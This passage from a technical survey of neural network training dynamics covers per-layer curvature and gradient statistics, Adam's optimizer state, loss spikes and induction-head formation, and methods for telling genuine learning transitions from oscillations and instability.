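The jump marks a change in how fast these networks learn, but it doesn't guarantee a good solution. In one fluid-flow problem, an ordinary network went through the jump and still ended with a test error of about 60%. A version that gave more weight to points with persistently large errors reached about 6%. On another problem, the reweighted network jumped earlier and reached a test error of 10% after 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary one. Reweighting changes the loss itself, so the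 comparison doesn't show that better agreement between gradients caused the faster learning.

Instability can also raise the ratio. If an oscillation throws w from 0 to 0.2 in the one-parameter model above, the mean gradient grows from 0 to 4 while the spread stays at 2, so the ratio rises from 0 to 2 even though the model has only moved away from its best answer. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues note that the test error often fell unevenly after the jump, possibly because training had reached the edge of stability. Oscillation alone would not explain why the error fell so steeply, but it could account for part of the rise in the ratio. Comparing the mean gradient on consecutive steps would help show whether it does, because an oscillation reverses the gradient's direction along the steepest axis at every step.

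## Can layer-by-layer statistics show where in a transformer a transition happens?

A transition may involve only a small part of a network. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found that circuits of three to six attention heads were necessary for induction in models with up to 7 billion parameters. A statistic computed over all the parameters could easily miss a change in so few heads. Measuring each layer or matrix separately makes such a change easier to see, but the layer whose statistic changes isn't always the one that has learned something.

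### Block curvature and per-layer gradient norms

A block is a group of parameters, such as one layer or one weight matrix. Its block curvature is the curvature of the loss when only those parameters change, given by their diagonal block of the Hessian. This matrix has its own largest eigenvalue, trace and spectrum. The per-layer gradient norm is the length of the part of the gradient for one layer's parameters.

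A large change in one layer can barely affect statistics computed over the whole network. Suppose a network has two blocks that don't interact, with top Hessian eigenvalues of 20 and 0.5. If the second rises to 10, the sharpness of the whole network stays at 20, because it is the larger of the two eigenvalues. The same can happen with gradient norms, because the squared norm of the whole gradient is the sum of the layers' squared norms. If two layers have norms of 10 and 0.1 and the second grows tenfold, the overall norm rises by only about 0.5%.

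Finding each block's top eigenvalue takes a separate calculation. Estimating the blocks' traces takes less compute, because the sum vᵀHv in Hutchinson's method splits into one part per block, so the same Hessian-vector products give estimates for every block.

### How transformer blocks differ

*Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the Hessian spectra of convolutional image classifiers and transformers. The spectra of the whole models looked alike at each stage of training, but the spectra of individual blocks were similar within each convolutional network and very different within each transformer.

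At initialization, the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged about 0.1 over all pairs of blocks in the two convolutional networks, 83 in GPT-2 and 286 in a vision transformer. Large differences between a transformer's blocks therefore exist before training, and they tend to shrink during it. The average for a pretrained GPT-2 was 19 at the start of fine-tuning, although the data had also changed.

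These differences help explain why transformers train better with Adam than with a single learning rate for all parameters. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that, for a class of quadratic losses, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian, while for Adam it grows with the largest such ratio within any one block. If one block has eigenvalues of 1 and 2 and another has 1,000 and 2,000, the ratio is 2,000 for the whole Hessian but only 2 within each block.

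*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found a consistent order of sharpness among the types of block. Sharpness here means the average curvature per parameter, not the largest eigenvalue. The paper estimates it by dividing a block's Fisher trace by its number of parameters, which takes a single backward pass.

| Block type | Function | Average curvature | Learning-rate multiplier |
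|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns tokens into vectors | Lowest | 10 |
| Query–key | Determines which tokens a head attends to | Second lowest | 8 |
| Feed-forward | Processes each position separately | Middle | 6 |
| Value–output | Determines what information a head passes on | Second highest | 4 |
| Normalization | Rescales activations | Highest | 1 |

The multipliers come from an experiment in which flatter blocks had higher learning rates. This lowered the final loss of a 250-million-parameter LLaMA model from 2.834 to 2.784. Doubling the rate for the normalization blocks alone left the loss almost unchanged at 2.837. The differences between blocks therefore affect how fast a model trains.

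### Is the emergence of this order a transition?

In GPT-2 and LLaMA models trained for 50,000 steps, the order appeared within the first 1,000 steps and then persisted. This timing suggests a possible link to induction heads, which also form early. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that they emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia models. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that induction and previous-token heads form within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

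Such percentages are weak evidence of a link, because training a model for twice as long halves them. The number of updates is more informative. With batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, induction heads would form after about 780 updates according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which is inside the same window. But learning-rate warmup also happens at the start of these runs and can change curvature by itself.

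The order also has a simpler explanation. If a network's output is a product of several weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the output divided by that weight, so smaller weights have larger gradients. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle* derives upper bounds on a block's average curvature that likewise shrink as its weights get larger, and also as its number of parameters grows. In a model of width 768, the bound for a normalization block would be 768 times the bound for a feed-forward matrix with the same weight norm.

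Upper bounds can't prove which block has more curvature, but they suggest that the ranking of blocks by curvature depends largely on the architecture and the scale of the weights. The emergence of this ranking doesn't count as a transition without independent evidence that the model's computation changed at the same time. Training a one-layer transformer, which can't form the two-layer induction circuit, would be a useful test. If the same ranking emerged at the same point in training, induction heads couldn't be the cause.

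The measurements are also too coarse to locate a circuit. They are averages over all blocks of the same type, and the study found no clear trend from layer to layer. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so if all of them contributed equally, a tenfold rise in one head's query–key curvature would raise the average by only 6%.

### Gradient profiles in stalled runs

Per-layer gradients can show where training has failed. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates, using three seeds for each of two designs, pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm models normalize the input to each attention or feed-forward step and add the step's output to the unnormalized signal, while post-norm models normalize after the addition.

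All three pre-norm runs reached a loss of about 4.5. One post-norm run reached 4.98, but the other two stalled near 7.67 from about update 250. At the last checkpoint of the stalled runs, the gradient norm was at most 0.000007 in each of layers 0 to 33 but 0.04 in layer 35, the last layer. In a pre-norm run, it was 0.15 in the first layer and between 0.02 and 0.06 in the others. The stalled networks' attention heads still spread attention almost evenly over the text, which is independent evidence that these networks had learned little.

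The position of the normalization may contribute to the problem. Each step of backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a matrix. In a pre-norm model, this matrix is the identity plus a contribution from the attention or feed-forward step, so one path carries the gradient back unchanged. A post-norm model has no such path, and if every layer halved the gradient, 34 layers would shrink it by a factor of more than 10 billion.

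But this kind of steady shrinkage doesn't fit the stalled runs. The gradient norm fell at least 5,700-fold between layers 35 and 33, so the gradient seems to shrink mostly near the top of the network. Emadi describes the profiles without identifying a cause. The profiles come from the end of the runs, long after the stall began, so the gradients may have vanished before or after the loss stopped improving.

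The post-norm run that succeeded is a good control because it has the same design as the stalled ones. Its gradients also grew towards the output, averaging 0.023 in layers 0–29 and reaching 0.14–0.20 in the final layers. A model can therefore learn even when its gradients are uneven across layers. Comparing the three runs around update 250 would show whether the near-zero gradients could have predicted the stall.

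### Following single attention heads

Wang and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) of individual attention heads in a two-layer language model. For each head, the sampler perturbed only that head's weights and kept all the others fixed. Each head needs its own samples, so covering all 16 heads takes 12,800 gradient evaluations per checkpoint, compared with 800 for the LLC of the whole model.

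The attention heads' local learning coefficient (LLC) curves started out similar and then diverged. Clustering the curves by their values over training produced groups that matched what the heads did by the end, such as attending to the previous token, performing induction or memorizing common sequences. Groups found in one run also carried over to runs with other seeds.

When the loss was measured on computer code, which contains many repeated names and phrases, the LLC of one of the two induction heads peaked several thousand steps before that of the other. To check this, the team disabled each head in turn by replacing its output with its average. With one head disabled, the remaining improvement in context use came at about the time the other head's LLC peaked. The whole-model analysis by Hoogland and colleagues had placed both heads in a single stage, from step 8,500 to step 17,000.

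This is good evidence that a local statistic can show when particular heads change, but the statistic doesn't give early warning. When the sampler perturbed both induction heads together, the LLC peaked near the end of the improvement in context use.

The head-level measurements also led to a previously unknown circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only relatively simple patterns. From about step 6,500, the LLC of several first-layer heads fell on these predictions relative to their LLC on ordinary text. The team suspected that these heads were switching from some simple patterns to supporting heads in the second layer. To test this, they disrupted only the signal from the first-layer heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The disruption began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they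 had predicted.

### Curvature while induction heads form

In the same study, Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace of each head as induction heads formed, and found some of the same structure as with the LLC. The traces of the previous-token heads stayed on a plateau until their connection to the induction heads was strongest. One induction head's trace peaked later than those of the other second-layer heads. The other induction head was hard to distinguish from heads that memorize sequences, and the traces measured on code were too noisy to separate the two.

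Curvature therefore contains some information about where the circuit forms, at least in this small model without feed-forward layers. But someone who didn't already know which heads perform induction could not have identified both of them from these curves.

A head's outputs also provide a local signal, and computing it requires no derivatives. Xu records a head's output vectors on a fixed set of texts and computes their participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which they vary. The ratio is 1 if the outputs lie along one line and 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. In a model with 51 million parameters, four of the 128 heads stood out at about step 800, just as the model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Disabling those four heads late in training cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while disabling four others in the same layer had no effect.

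For three heads in Pythia 1B, including an induction head, the participation ratio was elevated at or before the point where the head's attention pattern became clearly specialized. Without a threshold for "elevated", this doesn't establish how far in advance the ratio can indicate specialization. A high ratio also isn't specific to induction. In some first-layer heads in Pythia models, it starts near 60 with random weights and falls during training, and in the billion-parameter models, general-purpose heads rank above the induction circuit. Xu therefore also checks attention patterns and disables the candidate heads. These tests take less compute than block curvature, which would be worth measuring only if it did better.

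Any local method also has to measure every head, because a circuit can form in different places in different runs. The 51-million-parameter model learned to retrieve the code word in all six seeds, but with different heads. Singh and colleagues found that each second-layer head in their image-labelling transformer could learn the task when they disabled the others throughout training, although the loss dropped suddenly at different times.

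### Changes that originate in another block

A block's curvature depends on the weights of other blocks, so using it to locate a transition can identify the wrong layer. In the earlier example loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two layers. The first layer's block curvature is w₂² and the second's is w₁². If w₁ stays at 1 while w₂ grows from 0.1 to 1, the first layer's curvature rises 100-fold and the second's doesn't change, even though only the second layer has learned.

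Rescaling causes a similar problem. Changing the weights (w₁, w₂) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the output unchanged but changes the block curvatures from 1 and 1 to 0.01 and 100. The adaptive Hessian of Cheng and colleagues corrects for this, but it gives (w₁w₂)² for both layers, so it cannot show which layer changed.

Looking at blocks separately also leaves out the interactions between them. Zhang and colleagues treated each neuron as a block in a network with eight hidden neurons and found these interactions to be weak. But the large errors that Granziol and Juarev measured in language models suggest that interactions between layers are much stronger there. At (0, 0) in the example, both block curvatures are zero, but the full Hessian has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. The point is a saddle, where the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, and the only way to lower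 the loss is to change both layers together.

Induction heads may start from a similar situation. Singh and colleagues suggest that the loss plateau before induction heads form in their experiments could be a saddle point. The induction circuit spans two layers, and Hoogland and colleagues found that its heads began to work together before their attention patterns changed measurably, so a better test would measure the Hessian over a previous-token head and an induction head jointly. A negative eigenvalue that appears in the joint block but in neither head's own block would suggest that the two heads could lower the loss by changing together. Pairs of heads from the same layers that never join the circuit could serve as controls. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so a search would first need a way to select candidates that takes less compute.

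## What can be read from gradient norms and the optimizer's own state during a run?

Adam produces several statistics during training that take almost no extra computation to record. These statistics depend on the optimizer's settings as well as the network. The evidence so far concerns instability and slow drift, not known transitions such as grokking.

### What a run already records

Most large runs clip gradients, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a set limit. Clipping requires computing the norm, so logging its value before clipping takes no extra computation. This norm reflects both the slope of the loss and mini-batch noise. If the gradient noise scale is nine times the batch size, noise makes up 90% of the average squared norm, and doubling the mean gradient raises the norm by only 14%.

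Adam's first moment m approximates the mean gradient over about the last 1/(1 − β₁) updates, or 10 at β₁ = 0.9. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) notes that successive values of m are correlated because they share past noise. A smooth curve of m therefore doesn't show that the gradient is changing smoothly. The second moment ν approximates each parameter's mean squared gradient over about the last 1/(1 − β₂) updates.

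The size of the update and the cosine between m and the newest gradient show whether recent gradients point in similar directions. The table gives their values in three simple cases, with β₁ = 0.9 and a settled ν. The update size is the root mean square of the update over all parameters, excluding weight decay.

| Behaviour of the gradient | Update size divided by η | Cosine with m before the update | Cosine with m after the update |
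|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise around zero | 0.23 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Reverses at every step | 0.05 | −1 | 1 |

The cosine distinguishes a constant gradient from a reversing one only if m is taken from before the update, because afterwards m already contains the newest gradient.

*AOS* (Pandey, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics like these to decide when to switch optimizers. It treats a large ratio of update size to gradient norm as a sign of instability. With Adam, however, halving every gradient also doubles this ratio, because Adam's rescaling soon restores the update to its former size. In the paper's main CIFAR-100 run, the switches came at epochs 30 and 130 of 200. These are exactly the points, 15% and 65% of the way through, at which fixed rules allow the first switch and force the second. The switches are therefore weak evidence that the statistics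 detected separate phases of learning.

### The second moment as an estimate of the Fisher diagonal

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each parameter. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the true labels instead of labels sampled from the model. If a parameter's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across examples, that parameter's diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher matrix is μ² + σ².

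Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, so its second moment is about μ² + σ²/B, where B is the batch size. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, correct for this by multiplying by B, which gives

Bν ≈ Bμ² + σ².

Bν matches the empirical Fisher entry only if Bμ² is small compared with σ². With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the true entry is 1.01, but a batch of 10 gives 1.1 and a batch of 1,000 gives 11. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* points out that averaging over time does not remove the dependence on B. ν therefore falls when developers increase the batch size during a run, even if the network hasn't changed.

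Averaging over time also mixes in gradients computed at earlier parameter values. At β₂ = 0.999, Adam's default, the average covers about 1,000 updates. (Li and colleagues put it at about 10,000, which appears to be a slip.) If squared gradients suddenly quadrupled, ν would take about 690 updates to rise halfway to its new level. Induction heads can form in about that many updates, so the average could blur their formation. At β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, ν would rise halfway in about 14 updates, but the estimate for any single parameter is much noisier.

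*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) lists this lag as one of three approximations that Adam makes, along with using the true labels and ignoring off-diagonal entries. Using the true labels matters most when the model is confidently wrong, as in the earlier one-parameter classifier.

Despite these differences, Li and colleagues found that the second moment performed about as well as the empirical Fisher diagonal in six settings, including merging several fine-tuned models into one. Merging still works if every entry is wrong by the same factor, but detecting a transition is harder because the error could change between checkpoints.

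### Feedback and gradient reversal

Feedback through the second moment ν also keeps Adam near its stability limit. Cohen and colleagues had shown that when the preconditioned curvature exceeds the limit, a growing ν brings it back down. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* adds that below the limit, the gradients shrink, ν decays and the preconditioned curvature rises again.

Adam can therefore reach the edge of stability even if the curvature of the loss never changes. For example, on the loss (λ/2)w², Adam without momentum can make w alternate between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient's magnitude and √ν are then both λη/2. The preconditioned curvature, λ/√ν, equals 2/η for any λ, so it can't be used to infer the curvature of the loss in this case.

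With many parameters, the quantity that the feedback regulates is the active curvature, the preconditioned curvature along the preconditioned gradient:

W = η × (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) × (gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g) / (gᵀP⁻¹g),

where P is the preconditioner. The scaling puts the stability limit at 2. In a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full batches and no momentum, W settled at 2.02, while the preconditioned sharpness, scaled in the same way, was 3.35. At β₁ = 0.9, the values were 1.97 and 2.01. As with critical sharpness, the gap appears when the gradient lies partly outside the sharpest direction.

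Computing W requires an extra Hessian-vector product, but the effect of W near 2 is visible from the current gradient and a stored copy of the previous one. On a quadratic loss without momentum, the next gradient's component along the current one is (1 − W) times the current gradient's length, if one measures lengths and angles with Adam's rescaling, so at W = 2 the gradient reverses at every step.

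*Adam at the Edge of Stability* found this reversal in many small networks trained with full batches. The loss often kept falling smoothly because a slower movement continued during the oscillation. In one run with β₁ = 0.9, the loss at the midpoint between consecutive positions was about two-thirds of the loss at those positions.

The reversal was much less reliable in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter language model that the study trained on a fixed set of 64 sequences. The table shows how often consecutive gradients had a cosine below −0.5.

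| β₁ | β₂ | Sequences per update | Steps measured | Share of steps with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 64 (all) | 4,000–8,000 | 93% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 8 | 4,000–8,000 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 64 (all) | 4,000–8,000 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 32 | 4,000–8,000 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 8 | 4,000–8,000 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 64 (all) | 8,000–30,000 | 2–5% |

Language models usually train with momentum and mini-batches, and often with β₂ = 0.95. Each of these makes reversal rarer or eliminates it. Frequent reversal is good evidence that a run is oscillating at the edge of stability, but its absence is only weak evidence that training is stable, because gradient noise can also make training unstable, and at a lower curvature.

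### A false alarm from a frozen preconditioner

In *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, Ghosh (2026) trained a 241-parameter network using Adam with η = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9. Every five steps, Ghosh froze the preconditioner and computed the largest value of |1 − ηλᵢ|, where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian. A value above 1 should mean that small disturbances grow. The largest value rose from about 1 to about 33 over 600 steps, although the loss had dropped below 0.01 by step 50.

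Ghosh blames the frozen preconditioner, because the real one was changing quickly. A simpler explanation is that the formula |1 − ηλᵢ| omits momentum. It puts the stability limit at 2/η, but with momentum at β₁ = 0.9 the limit is 38/η. If the curvature is positive, a value of 33 corresponds to a preconditioned curvature of 34/η, which is still below 38/η. The climb may have been Adam's usual approach to the stability limit as the gradients and ν shrank.

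### Gradient norms before loss spikes

The best test of whether the gradient norm can predict loss spikes comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team studied the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, and defined a spike as a loss more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. They estimated how the chance of a spike starting depended on earlier gradient norms, controlling for the timing of previous spikes and restarts.

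The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In those steps, each standard deviation of increase in its logarithm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first part of training and by 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps before the spike had no measurable effect. The team cautions that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it.

Even a real warning of this strength would produce mostly false alarms. The first part of training had 83 spikes in the 210,000 steps that led to the final model, or about one every 2,500 steps. At that rate, an increase of two standard deviations would raise the chance of a spike starting at a given step to only about 1 in 700.

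One incident suggests that the state of a run can contain signs of a coming spike that are not visible in the gradient norm. After a spike near step 199,555, the team repeatedly restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. When the team went back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. The saved weights and optimizer state, together with the data that followed, were apparently enough to cause a spike about 40 steps later.

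The same team's report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, *K2-V2* (2025), found that spikes in the loss and in the gradient norm were both more common in the first half of training, but this doesn't show whether the loss or the gradient norm spiked first. Most of the loss spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, whereas only 52% did in the most similar K2-Horizon model. The team suspects the difference comes from the learning rate, which decayed in the earlier model but stayed at its peak in the later one. The only K2-Horizon model with a decaying rate had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%, but it was also the smallest.

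*K2-Horizon* also uses the term "phase transition" for a change in the training setup at step 210,000 of the largest model's training. The engineers switched to a new mix of data, discarded the optimizer's state and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The average loss was 0.88 before the change and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it, but these values come from different data. A jump in a statistic at this point would show only that the statistic responds to such changes, so the event is more useful as a control than as an example of a learning transition.

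### Why gradient norms rise late in training

The gradient norm can also drift for thousands of steps because of weight decay and the learning rate schedule. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains this with a layer whose output goes straight into a normalization layer. Multiplying the layer's weights w by a constant doesn't change the network's output, so the gradient g is at right angles to w. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, a step of plain gradient descent therefore gives

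‖w‖² ← (1 − ηγ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Weight decay shrinks the weights and the gradient step lengthens them. The two effects balance when

‖g‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2γ/η).

Cutting η tenfold raises this ratio by a factor of about 3.2. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so at the new balance the weights are smaller and the gradients larger, each by a factor of about 1.8, other things being equal. Near the end of a schedule, η can fall too quickly for the weights to reach this balance, but the gradient norm still rises.

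Defazio observed this in a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. Making weight decay proportional to the learning rate, which keeps γ/η constant, largely removed the rise and lowered the loss. This is strong evidence that the rise came from the training settings and not from a transition. In an image classifier, the same correction removed the rapid rise at the end but left a slow, unexplained increase throughout training.

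Weight decay can affect the gradient norm even in a method that does not rely on a decaying learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that, with such a method, the norm more than doubled at a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier at 0.002.

The gradient norm doesn't always rise late in training. In *K2-V2*, it peaked about halfway through and then fell, although the learning rate was decaying, and the team has no explanation yet. Logging each layer's weight norm would help in such cases. For a layer of the kind Defazio describes, rescaling the weights leaves the product ‖g‖‖w‖ unchanged, so if the gradient norm rises but this product doesn't, the rise comes from shrinking weights. Transformer layers fit that description only approximately.

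## How can a real transition be told from an oscillation or a loss spike?

Oscillations and loss spikes both begin when curvature rises above the level at which the optimizer is stable. The curvature soon returns to that level in an oscillation, but in a spike it stays higher for long enough to make the loss jump. A transition can happen at the same time as a spike, so a spike neither proves nor rules out that the network has learned something new.

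### How Adam produces spikes

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reproduced spikes on the loss ½w², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate η below 2. With Adam, at much lower learning rates, the loss fell smoothly and then spiked. If ν is Adam's running average of the squared gradient, each spike began when η/√ν reached about 38, the stability limit for β₁ = 0.9.

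The curvature is constant here, so the cause must be ν. Each step sets ν to β₂ times its old value plus (1 − β₂) times the newest squared gradient. Once the gradient is very small, the second term is negligible and √ν shrinks by a factor of √β₂ per step. The preconditioned curvature therefore grows by a factor of 1/√β₂ per step until it passes the limit.

The gradient then starts to grow, but ν keeps falling until the squared gradient exceeds it. If the gradient has dropped to 1% of √ν, it must grow about 100-fold before that happens, which means a 10,000-fold rise in the loss if the loss is quadratic. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782 and ν did not recover until step 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, ν responded quickly and the loss only oscillated.

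Bai and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, so ν decays and the preconditioned sharpness climbs.
3. The preconditioned sharpness passes the limit, the gradient turns towards the steepest direction, and the loss jumps.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise ν.
5. The preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

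They proved that these stages occur for a single parameter without momentum. The evidence for larger networks is experimental. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes rarer. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) likewise made a smooth transformer run spiky by changing only β₂.

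Spikes also occur with plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's ν. Li, Xu and Zhang (2024), who observed them in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, attribute these spikes to regions where curvature is sharper at lower loss, as in the narrowing valley used to illustrate self-stabilization. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that both causes probably interact in large models and that nobody has cleanly separated them.

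Tian and Paquette also produced spikes with stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic loss, where neither cause applies. Spikes appeared close to the learning rate at which training diverged, and only when a few input directions dominated the data. In their example with spikes, the largest direction accounted for about half of the input variance, compared with less than 1% in the example without spikes. When many directions matter about equally, their random fluctuations average out.

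### Why curvature along the gradient predicts spikes better

Sharpness above the limit does not raise the loss immediately. On a quadratic, one step of gradient descent raises the loss only if

gᵀHg / ‖g‖² > 2/η.

The left side is the curvature along the gradient. In the earlier example L = 10w₁² + ½w₂², the sharpness is 20, which exceeds the limit of 18.2 at η = 0.11. At the starting point (0.01, 1), the curvature along the gradient is only 1.7, and the loss falls from 0.501 to 0.087 over ten steps. Meanwhile, w₁ grows 20% per step and w₂ shrinks 11%, which turns the gradient towards w₁. By step 10, the curvature along the gradient is 18.9, and the next step raises the loss.

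Bai and colleagues found the same delay in small networks. In one run with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. In another, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at epoch 179, but the spike began only at epoch 184, just as the curvature along the gradient crossed it too.

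The condition is a better match partly because it is almost the definition of a rise in loss at the next step. It gives fewer false alarms than sharpness but also less warning. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, it is equivalent to critical sharpness exceeding 2/η, so forward passes alone can test it.

Mini-batch noise makes the signal less reliable. For a transformer with about 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues required the curvature to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps. This rule matched all seven spikes, but classifying a step requires the measurement from the next one, so the rule is better suited to identifying spikes than to forecasting them.

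### Batch size, arithmetic and extreme tokens

Raising the batch size can cause a spike because the learning rate often rises with it. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a fourfold increase in batch size doubles the learning rate. A learning rate at 80% of its stability limit would then be at 160%, other things being equal. In the spikes they saw, the loss recovered within a few steps.

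The instability more likely starts with the higher learning rate than with Adam's second moment, ν, lagging behind the change, which is the cause Sakip and colleagues give. A larger batch has less gradient noise, which by itself would lower ν and lengthen the steps further. It is more likely that ν ends the instability once the gradients have grown.

Low-precision arithmetic can cause a slower failure. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. Suppose a model gives two tokens scores of 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both scores should not change the probabilities, but in bfloat16 both results round to −1,024, so the probabilities become equal.

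In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that Adam can make the average score drift far enough for this to matter. They trained language models with 28 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. In all five runs with standard mixed precision, the loss rose late in training and did not recover, while it stayed stable in all five runs with a 32-bit output layer. The learning rate was unusually high, so these failures may be rarer in ordinary runs.

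Brief spikes can come from very few tokens. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues eliminated the major spikes in a 162-million-parameter model by ignoring about 0.2% of tokens, although training then converged to a worse loss. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100 each, they add 0.2 to the average. Such a spike would barely move the median token loss, so comparing the mean with the median is a simple check.

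*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches at spikes often contained long repeated sequences, but the same sequence could trigger a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or in one data order and not in another. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes only delayed the spikes. The repeated sequences therefore seem to expose an existing instability.

### Four kinds of spike

Bai and colleagues sorted spikes by what happened to training and test loss. They trained a transformer to find marked items in sequences, with all 1,800 training examples in each batch and 200 examples for testing.

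| Kind | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses are falling | Both resume their fall |
| Benign | Training loss is very low, test loss is high | Test loss falls rapidly |
| Malignant | Both losses are low | Training loss recovers, but test loss levels off |
| Catastrophic | Both losses are low | Neither recovers |

A benign spike looks like grokking, which other researchers have linked to slingshots. But all four kinds of spike occurred when the curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit, so measuring that curvature does not distinguish them. Bai and colleagues say it is an open question what makes a spike benign or malignant.

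Loss spikes can also accompany lasting changes inside a network. Li, Xu and Zhang found that spikes can make the incoming weights of different neurons in a layer line up, which reduces the network's effective size. Determining whether a spike causes an improvement in test loss or only coincides with it requires an intervention.

### Compare curvature with the right limit

If the normalized sharpness (sharpness divided by its limit) stays well below 1 throughout an event, optimizer instability is an unlikely cause. A value near or above 1 makes instability plausible but does not rule out a transition, since many healthy runs stay near the limit. The measurements need to cover the start of the event, because a checkpoint saved after a spike may already be back in the stable range.

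The limit must match the optimizer and the batch size. For small batches and plain stochastic gradient descent, Tian and Paquette use the learning rate η that satisfies

(1/B) Σ ηλᵢ / (2 − ηλᵢ) = 1,

where B is the batch size and λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 20, 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.1 and batches of 8, the highest stable η is about 0.016. The full-batch formula gives 0.1. Someone who used the full-batch limit would calculate a normalized sharpness of only 0.16 for a run that was about to diverge.

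### Check whether held-out behaviour changes and stays changed

If performance on held-out data drops during a spike and then returns to its old level, there is no evidence of a transition. A new ability should produce a lasting improvement, while a lasting decline may be damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter language model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which have little effect, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results towards chance.

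Validation loss is not enough to identify a real transition, because it can spike too. Measuring the suspected ability directly is better. For a language model, this could mean measuring how much it gains from context. Several measurements are necessary both before and after the event, because single checkpoints are noisy.

### Branch from an earlier checkpoint

Researchers can distinguish a loss spike from a transition by restarting training from a checkpoint before the event, with the same data but a lower learning rate or β₂. If the spike disappears and the ability still develops, the ability did not depend on the spike. If neither appears, either the spike was necessary or the new setting prevented the learning.

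An unmodified branch should run alongside as a control. The checkpoint must come from before the instability starts to build up.

A lower learning rate is the more misleading of the two changes. Halving it can double the number of steps a transition takes, so the transition may seem to have vanished in a short branch. A lower rate can also create a transition. Li, Xu and Zhang cite work in which networks stayed on a plateau at a high learning rate because they could not fit the harder patterns, and accuracy jumped when the rate fell.

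A spike that still occurs after the learning rate is lowered may not be a transition either. Bai and colleagues proved for a simple quadratic that gradually lowering the learning rate does not keep Adam stable if β₂ is close enough to 1. At β₂ = 0.999, halving the learning rate delays instability by only about 1,400 steps when √ν shrinks as fast as it can.

Lowering β₂ reduces the lag in ν more directly, but it can also let Adam enter sharper regions. Another option is to raise ε, the small constant that Adam adds to √ν. Raising ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike suppressed the spike in one of Bai and colleagues' small networks. But if √ν is 0.001, an ε of 0.1 makes the steps about 100 times shorter, so it has the same drawback as a large cut in the learning rate.

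### Average the weights over the oscillation

Averaging the weights from several nearby steps removes much of an oscillation without affecting training. An apparent change came from the oscillation if it disappears in the averaged model, but if it remains, the network's underlying path has changed.

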